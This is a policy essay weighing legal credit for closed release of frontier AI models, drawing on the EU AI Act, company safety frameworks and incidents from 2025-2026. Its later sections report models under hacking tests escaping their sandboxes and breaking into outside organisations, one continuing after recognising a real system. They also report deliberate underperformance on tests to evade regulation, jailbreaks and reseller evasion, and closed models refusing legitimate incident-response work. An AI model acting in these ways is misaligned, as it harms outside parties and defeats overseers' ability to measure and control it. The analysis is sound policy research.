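*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) divides a developer's controls into two kinds. Use controls determine who can use a model and for what. A developer can build them into the model, by training it to refuse certain requests, or into the access procedure, by vetting customers and banning those who break the rules. Modification controls stop people from changing or rebuilding the model to bypass the use controls. A developer that publishes the weights gives up the modification controls, and most of the use controls then fail too.

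Shevlane's example of a failed compromise is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce any text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. A developer can limit a model to harmless functions by offering it as a service, but not by publishing only part of it.

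Shevlane suggested that governments could give structured access "legal backing" by setting standards for deployment. Such standards would require developers to control access but would not reduce their other duties.

In 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recommended that developers keep some very capable models closed, at least at first. It also recommended a more thorough risk assessment before an open release than before a closed one, which would mean less work for closed developers than for open ones. But it listed only liability, licensing and fines as means of enforcement, and offered closed developers no legal concession.

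Later work mostly follows the same pattern. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with downloads limited to approved researchers where a public release would be too risky. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that existing capability thresholds determine what developers must do but do little to determine who may obtain a capability, and proposes using the same thresholds to sort users into tiers. Neither proposal would reward a developer for restricting access. Tse and colleagues come closer by accepting higher risk thresholds for closed models, but their proposal is a risk-management framework for companies, not a law.

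The clearest proposal for a legal reward is in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which suggests tax credits, grants or liability protection for any developer that tests its models well, publishes good documentation and releases the models responsibly. It recommends these incentives "particularly for open-weight models", so they are not really a credit for closed release.

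### Three forms of credit

The most generous credit would lower a model's designation. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the company offered the model only as a controlled service, the law could treat it as an ordinary general-purpose model. The company would then be free of all the duties in Article 55, including the duty to protect the weights from theft. That would be perverse, because the model stays closed only if its weights are protected.

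A legislature could instead keep the designation and reduce particular duties. It might give a closed developer a shorter waiting period before launch, or let it delay publishing its risk report. The developer would still have to secure the weights and report incidents. This approach takes more drafting, because legislators have to decide for each duty whether closed release makes it less necessary.

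Third, the law could protect the developer from liability. If a criminal used the model to cause harm and the victims sued, a developer that had met the law's conditions would have a defence. That defence could be complete, or it could be a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the victims could try to disprove.

Ordinary negligence law may already favour closed developers somewhat. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists the ability to limit harm after release as one way a developer can show due care, and a company that can ban users has that ability. The paper also notes that liability is hard to enforce when a malicious person comes between the developer and the harm. Because developers already have considerable protection in such cases, a legal shield might add little incentive while making it harder for victims to get compensation.

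### Can safeguards undo an EU designation?

In the EU, a developer might try to claim a lower designation when it notifies the Commission that its model has reached the threshold. Article 52(2) allows the developer to argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". It could claim that the model is less capable than one would expect from its training computation, or that it is very capable but still safe.

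A developer's claim about its model's capability can succeed, but the developer bears the burden of proof. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks for actual or forecast test results and strongly advises developers to add other details, such as the model's architecture, training techniques and expected use of tools. Such a claim may be more likely to succeed as time passes, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and those become more capable.

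A claim based on safeguards will almost certainly fail. According to paragraph 40 of the guidelines, measures the developer has taken or plans to take are "not suitable grounds" for excluding a highly capable model from classification as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission reasons that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. The developer can, however, count the same safeguards towards its duty to reduce risk under Article 55.

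A developer would have only a weak argument that hosting a model is a fact about its release and not a safeguard, even though paragraph 40 doesn't mention closed deployment. The Code of Practice gives staged access as an example of a safeguard, and Article 52 refers to the model's characteristics, which are the same whoever hosts it. A developer may also have to notify the Commission before it finishes training, when it might not have decided how to release the model.

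The Commission's interpretation could still be wrong in law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the Act defines systemic risk separately from the rule that classifies models. Under that definition, high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because the risk must also be significant and able to spread widely through products built on the model. A very capable model with nearly perfect safeguards might not meet the definition. The Commission's FAQ also lets developers argue that a model poses no systemic risk "for other reasons" than limited capability.

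The Commission's position makes sense as policy, because if good safeguards removed the designation, they would also remove the legal duty to maintain them. A developer whose arguments succeed must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, but this relies on the company to report that it has weakened its own safeguards. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments.

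Limited access could also help a developer when the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that 10,000 business users create a presumption of market impact, and a model that only 200 organisations could use would be far below that number. The Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities.

### What companies do now

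Companies' own safety policies also assess capability and safeguards separately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's procedure, which calls for one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The safeguards report covers each way a particular deployment could cause severe harm, the measures against it and the risk that remains. An internal group then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for that deployment. Better filters can therefore determine whether OpenAI releases a model, even though they don't make it less capable.

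Anthropic made such a decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In tests, the model had independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, explains that this ability could help attackers as well as defenders. The company therefore offered the model only to selected partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

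According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners with access had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by 2 June, when the company announced about 150 more partners. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a week after that announcement, the company released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards against infrastructure hacking and questions about sensitive biology. Users who already had the preview could get Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

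The later versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This makes it difficult to give credit to a model, because a law that classified models by their weights couldn't treat Mythos 5.2 as restricted and Fable 5.2 as public. The law would instead have to assess each service separately and base the duties for the underlying model on the service that gives the public the most access to the model's capabilities.

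Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without any legal credit, and the model's system card states that the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, didn't require the restriction. A credit would have rewarded the company for something it was going to do anyway. A credit might make more difference to a developer that was undecided, or whose competitors were about to publish their weights.

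### A worked example

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model. If the model is available only through a hosted service and 5% of the attempts get past its safeguards, 50 succeed. If the weights are public, people can remove the safeguards, and in this example all 1,000 succeed, so closed release appears to be 20 times safer.

But the weights of a closed model can also become public, because someone steals them, an employee leaks them or the company later decides to publish. If there is a 10% chance that this happens before anyone makes the attempts, the expected number of successes is:

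(0.9 × 50) + (0.1 × 1,000) = 45 + 100 = 145

The advantage falls to about sevenfold (1,000 ÷ 145). More than two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the weights become public.

| Attempts that get past safeguards | Chance the weights become public | Expected successes | Advantage over open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 50 | 20 times |
| 5% | 10% | 145 | 6.9 times |
| 2.5% | 10% | 122.5 | 8.2 times |
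| 5% | 5% | 97.5 | 10.3 times |
| 0% | 10% | 100 | 10 times |

With these numbers, halving the chance of a leak helps more than halving the number of attempts that get past the safeguards. Even perfect safeguards would make closed release only 10 times safer than open release if the chance of a leak stayed at 10%. An official who tested a company's safeguards but not its security would miss most of the risk.

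The 5% figure also doesn't account for persistence. Suppose the 1,000 attempts come from 50 people who each try 20 times, with a 5% chance of success each time. Each person has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), so about 32 of the 50 succeed, and closed release prevents only about 18 from misusing the model. If the company bans people after two attempts and they can't open new accounts, only about 5 succeed.

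The comparison also assumes that people give up when the service turns them away. If they can download an equally capable open model, closed release may prevent very little.

### Conditions for a credit

A developer should therefore have to do more than keep its weights private. A law could require it to meet five conditions:

- It monitors how people use the model and keeps records long enough to notice repeated attempts at misuse. Anthropic by default keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. Some security customers that already had an agreement against data retention can keep it for now, which shows how monitoring can conflict with customers' wish for privacy.
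- It checks users' identities, at least before giving them the most dangerous capabilities, so that people it has banned can't easily return. Anthropic has separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists.
- It can withdraw access quickly, from one customer or from all of them. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 during the export controls of 2026.
- It protects the weights from outside attackers and from its own staff, and independent experts test that protection.
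- It gives officials notice before it publishes the weights or otherwise widens access. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, so a yearly review could easily miss such a change.

The notice period would have to be long enough for officials to assess the model without its safeguards. The credit should end when the new release begins. It should also end if someone steals the weights and publishes them, even if the company did nothing wrong, because the lower risk that justified the credit no longer exists. Whether the company should also pay a fine depends on how careful it was.

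### Objections

One objection is that a credit would reward large companies for selling access to closed models, which they already do. They can spread the cost of monitoring over many customers, while a small laboratory may not be able to afford it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warns that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. Shevlane suggested reducing the cost by having a central organisation host many developers' models and decide who gets access to what. A university could then earn the credit without running its own service.

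Shared hosting doesn't fully answer the concern about power. Shevlane replies that people who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no say over how others use it. Public rules on access could give them that say. This argument is persuasive if governments or independent bodies set the rules. A credit that left every decision about access to the developer would increase the developer's power without giving the public a say.

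Officials would also struggle to check whether a company deserved the credit. Özcan and colleagues write that nobody outside a company can verify whether it follows its safety framework or whether the framework works. Safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) could help, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes them as still at an early stage for frontier AI.

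Anthropic's announcements in June 2026 show how little an official could learn from a company's own statements. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the highly robust safeguards needed to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone, and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June, it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. The statements may be compatible, because Anthropic had been improving the safeguards for months and may have finished that week. But an official could not have judged from these announcements alone whether the safeguards were good enough.

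Companies might also try to game the assessment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes ways to avoid the EU's systemic-risk classification, such as making a model deliberately underperform on tests, or using a large model to train a smaller one that stays below the compute threshold. A company seeking a credit could similarly tune its filters to block the questions it expected from examiners. Licensed testers could make this harder by attacking the service without warning from ordinary customer accounts. If too many of their attempts succeeded, the company would lose the credit. The cost of such testing could use up much of what the credit saves.

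Another problem is that a company can cause harm with a model before any customer has access. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely inside the company on 24 February, six weeks before it announced the restricted release. It first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems, a step it had not taken with earlier models. The model's system card nevertheless describes problematic actions by early internal versions, and problems in Anthropic's safety processes that the company found after internal use began.

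Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent accidents of this kind. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse than proprietary release does, so there is no good basis for reducing a closed developer's duties on that risk. A credit should apply only to duties on misuse or accidents involving people outside the company. Rules on internal testing and use should stay the same.

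Some difference in treatment is fair if the hosted service really does reduce risk, though supporters of open models can object that any advantage for closed developers penalizes open ones. Legislators could limit the credit to models that already face heavy duties, so that it would not affect the many smaller open models. But they might also make the standard duties stricter because they expect most large companies to get the credit, and open developers would bear most of the increase. The incentives in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* avoid this problem, because a developer can earn them through good testing and documentation without keeping its weights private.

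### The opposite bargain

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed giving companies relief from antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can cooperate, in return for opening their model weights. The leading American laboratories want Congress to grant such relief so that they can work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models by Chinese companies. Under the proposal, any laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

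The institute is mainly concerned that developers around the world increasingly build on Chinese models. These accounted for 41% of open-weight model downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of the Chinese models had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, but only 29% of the American ones did. The institute argues that American companies publish models too irregularly for other developers to plan around them.

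The published models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough for anyone to download, without giving away too much of the laboratories' intellectual property. The institute admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow. If evaluators rejected most candidates, the companies could get the antitrust protection while publishing very little, unless the law made the protection depend on actual releases.

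A law could combine this bargain with a credit for closed release. A company might receive the credit while its model was among the most capable, then publish the weights after an independent evaluation. But if publishing ended the credit, the company would have a reason to keep insisting that the model was too dangerous to open. Legislators could avoid this by ending the credit once other open models had the same dangerous capabilities, whether or not the company had published its own.

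## How much safer is closed release in practice?

A credit for closed release makes sense only if hosted services prevent harm that public downloads would allow. Nobody appears to have published the direct comparison described earlier, between people using a leading hosted model with its safeguards and people using it without them. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers the advantages of closed release one at a time, and it is much better for some than for others.

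### Monitoring and bans

Insurance Business' *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking* describes a serious case of misuse that a developer detected and stopped. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to look for weaknesses in computer systems and collect login details. Anthropic called the campaign the first publicly documented espionage operation to rely largely on autonomous AI.

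The case shows that monitoring can catch a capable attacker, although the group had already put the model to use by then. It can't show how many other groups Anthropic missed. If a company catches a share *p* of all harmful operations and reports *D* of them, the number it missed is:

missed = D × (1 − p) ÷ p

Suppose a company reports 50 operations in a year:

| Share that monitoring catches | Operations reported | Operations missed |
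|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | about 6 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 50 | 450 |

The company would publish the same report in all three cases. If it reported 100 operations the following year, that could mean more misuse or better monitoring. Statistics from outside the company don't help much either. In its commentary on Anthropic's first year of misuse reports, Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's finding that 31% of data breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. That figure doesn't show which attackers used AI or whose models they used.

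A regulator could use the unannounced tests from customer accounts suggested earlier to make a rough estimate of how much misuse goes undetected, though real attackers may hide better than testers do.

Misuse reports still help defenders, who would get nothing comparable from the developer of a downloaded model. Mishcon de Reya concludes that the number of tools and techniques an attacker uses no longer reliably shows how dangerous they are, because carrying out a whole attack now takes less skill. This also makes monitoring harder, since a company can't concentrate on the customers who look sophisticated.

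A company can also keep records without noticing what is in them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, the earliest in April. The search took two days, but the evidence had been in the records for up to three months. The tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to customers, so they don't measure how well that monitoring works, but they do show the value of having records to search. Anthropic requires only 30 days of data retention for customers of its Fable 5 model, so a similar search of their requests might not reach back three months.

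### What attackers used in late 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend themselves against hacking, reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs let an AI model carry out an attack with little human help, and their makers originally intended them for security teams testing their own defences. According to the NCSC, the attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", a phrase its chief technology officer Whitehouse (2026) also quotes in *CTO at NCSC Summary*.

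A reseller gets access to a closed model and sells it to others, so the developer may never learn who is using the account. Closed release therefore did not keep these attackers from using closed models, but it probably made their access less dependable, because a developer can shut a reseller's account once it notices the abuse.

The passages that Martin and Whitehouse quote don't include how many attackers used each kind of model, so the finding can't settle how much release mode matters. The controls on hosted services might be working well and driving attackers elsewhere if nearly all of them used open models, but the controls would look weak if most attackers bought resold access. The finding does show that checking a customer's identity at sign-up is not enough to earn a credit if the customer can pass the account to strangers.

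The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with common tools, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently than before. Low prices may therefore help these attackers as much as missing safeguards do. Some victims temporarily lost a service, and others had intruders in their systems. The agency thought that ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the frameworks were easy to detect, at least for now, because they make so much noise.

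### Withdrawing a model

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to tell which users the order covered, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

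No government could have suspended access to downloaded weights, but it is much less clear whether the suspension made anyone safer. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor software flaws that were already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if it was right, anyone who wanted that help could have switched to another model.

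By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost it without warning, though the company's other models stayed online. The order also took Mythos 5 away from some of its users who were specially vetted organisations using it as a defensive tool. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, points out that the order came just as the telecoms company BT became the first UK business to announce publicly that it was in Anthropic's security partnership, which used Mythos.

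ICAEW also reports that many countries are now considering how to build their own AI capabilities. A foreign bank or ministry that wants to avoid suddenly losing access to a model again can also switch to an open one. If enough customers switch after each withdrawal, the next one can affect fewer people.

A company that knew more about its users could have obeyed the order while cutting off fewer of them. Limits imposed before a release disrupt users even less, because nobody depends on the model yet. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had been asked to offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners.

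### Safeguards on hosted and downloaded models

People can remove the safeguards that developers train into open-weight models, while safeguards on a hosted service are harder to defeat. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the company, government testers from the United States and Britain, and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. By 12 June nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden hacking help. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, and relied on monitoring to catch the people who used it.

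That is encouraging, but it is a company's description of its own product, written during a dispute about that product. It also omits the number a regulator would need, the share of realistic attempts that get through. Thousands of hours of testing could be consistent with a very low share or a moderate one.

Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that still work after a model is downloaded. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data so that the model never learned the dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged documents by searching for a list of terms related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a second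 program checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They first had to discard many of the questions, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%. On a stricter version, in which the models could not compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability in other subjects.

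The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models still substantially resisted relearning it, whereas safeguards added after the original training had failed with less than a tenth as much further training. Training on harmless text, which can accidentally weaken other safeguards, did not restore the knowledge. This is the best evidence so far that a developer can publish a model's weights and still withhold some knowledge from the people who download them.

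The method has several limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues describe themselves:

- The models were small. By the formula used earlier for the EU's threshold, each took about 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹), or 2.3 × 10²², operations to train. That is about 1/440 of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and nobody can assume that the result holds for a model that reasons far better.
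- The attacks were modest too. Someone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can usually afford thousands. The harder part may be getting good data, since the test's makers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions. That would deter most individuals but not a government.
- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who also retrained the model.
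- Filtering doesn't seem to stop a model from producing abuse or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works only for precise facts found in a small share of the training documents.

If they are right about the last point, filtering will probably do less against hacking than against biological weapons. Much of what a model needs to break into a computer network is ordinary knowledge of programming and networks, which a developer couldn't remove without ruining the model for its customers. The attackers in the NCSC's report relied on common tools and known weaknesses.

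Closed developers can also filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a hosted model could look up the removed knowledge in a private database only when a trusted user needs it. Filtering could therefore make both kinds of release safer without removing the difference between them.

### A laboratory trial in biology

Safeguards against biological misuse reduce risk only to the extent that a model would otherwise help someone cause harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured how much models help novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Over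 eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

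The rest of the results lean slightly the other way. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

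The trial had only nine successes in all, so its main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by two and a half. It rules out a very large benefit for novices working alone over eight weeks, but not a smaller one.

The trial is relevant to release mode because the companies' safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous questions, were off. A filter can't prevent more help than the unfiltered model would have given, so if that help was modest in mid-2025, filters on hosted models were preventing only a modest amount of laboratory success by people like the participants. The trial doesn't show how much the models would help trained biologists, who might ask better questions.

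*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of work done entirely on a computer, found a much bigger effect. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The two studies are compatible if AI is better at answering questions about biology than at teaching people to do it. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

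The trial's result applies to the models of mid-2025 and is a poor guide to those of late 2026. Participants struggled partly because the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models could well make fewer such mistakes, since choosing sequences and materials is work on a computer. Learning to handle cells and liquids may improve more slowly. Nobody can tell from this trial how much better participants would do overall with newer models.

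Results from hacking tests have gone out of date within months. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, while the later GPT-6 Astra broke into it in every completed run. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, so legislators who read such a study will usually be learning about older models. Written tests like those in OpenAI's gpt-oss study are quicker to repeat, but they may overstate what a novice could do in a laboratory.

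### Harm from models under test

In July 2026 it emerged that closed models had harmed outside organisations with no customer involved. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment with no direct internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems because they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) named one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was an internal prototype the company never intended to release.

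Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several login credentials, but saw no sign that it had altered any public models. OpenAI has said that its security team noticed the unusual activity internally. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether OpenAI was also a victim. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own models were responsible.

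That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its test runs. It found three incidents in six runs, about one in every 23,500 runs it reviewed. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake between the company and its testing partner had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data, and it continued after recognising the system was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by publication had not noticed anything.

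The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then had its own incident. On 28 July, its security team detected unusual transfers of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unauthorised action by AI agents against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies the model involved as Mythos 5.

| Who ran the test | Models | Internet access | Who was affected |
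|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, an internal prototype and possibly others | No direct access, but the models got out | Hugging Face and a few accounts on other services |
| Anthropic and a testing partner | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Left open by mistake | Three organisations |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos 5 | Given deliberately | Real people and organisations |

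In all three cases the testers had switched off some or all of the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its own tests. Closed release therefore offers protection through the service that customers use, and a company that planned to publish its weights would run the same risk while testing the model.

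This supports the earlier conclusion that a credit should not change the rules on internal testing. Those rules must also apply before deployment, because OpenAI's prototype would never have been deployed, and the American state laws don't count giving a model to an outside evaluator as deployment. Anthropic's case shows that officials can't rely on the organisations harmed to raise the alarm either.

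Controlling the weights did help once the companies knew what had happened. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations the day it found the first signs of trouble. An open-weight developer could do the same only before publishing the weights.

### Defenders who needed an open model

Hugging Face's response to the break-in is the strongest recent example of an open model helping a defender. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff needed to reconstruct what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. This meant submitting the attacker's real commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder.

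The company ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. The stolen credentials in the records also stayed inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", which suggests the models did some of it.

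Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a reason to tell this story. But its account is specific, and OpenAI confirms that the investigation was already under way with open models when the two companies connected. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted services, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Smaller organisations may not have the hardware to do that. GLM-5.2 also never refused in CAISI's ten tasks on developing software attacks, and the lack of refusals that made it useful to Hugging Face would make it useful to an intruder too.

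Closed developers try to solve this problem with tiered access. After the incident, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security teams, which should mean fewer refusals from OpenAI's models next time. This wouldn't have changed the refusals from Anthropic's models. A defender relying on hosted models would need approval from each provider before an attack began, would still have to send sensitive records to another company, and could lose access to the model overnight, as the users of Mythos 5 did in June.
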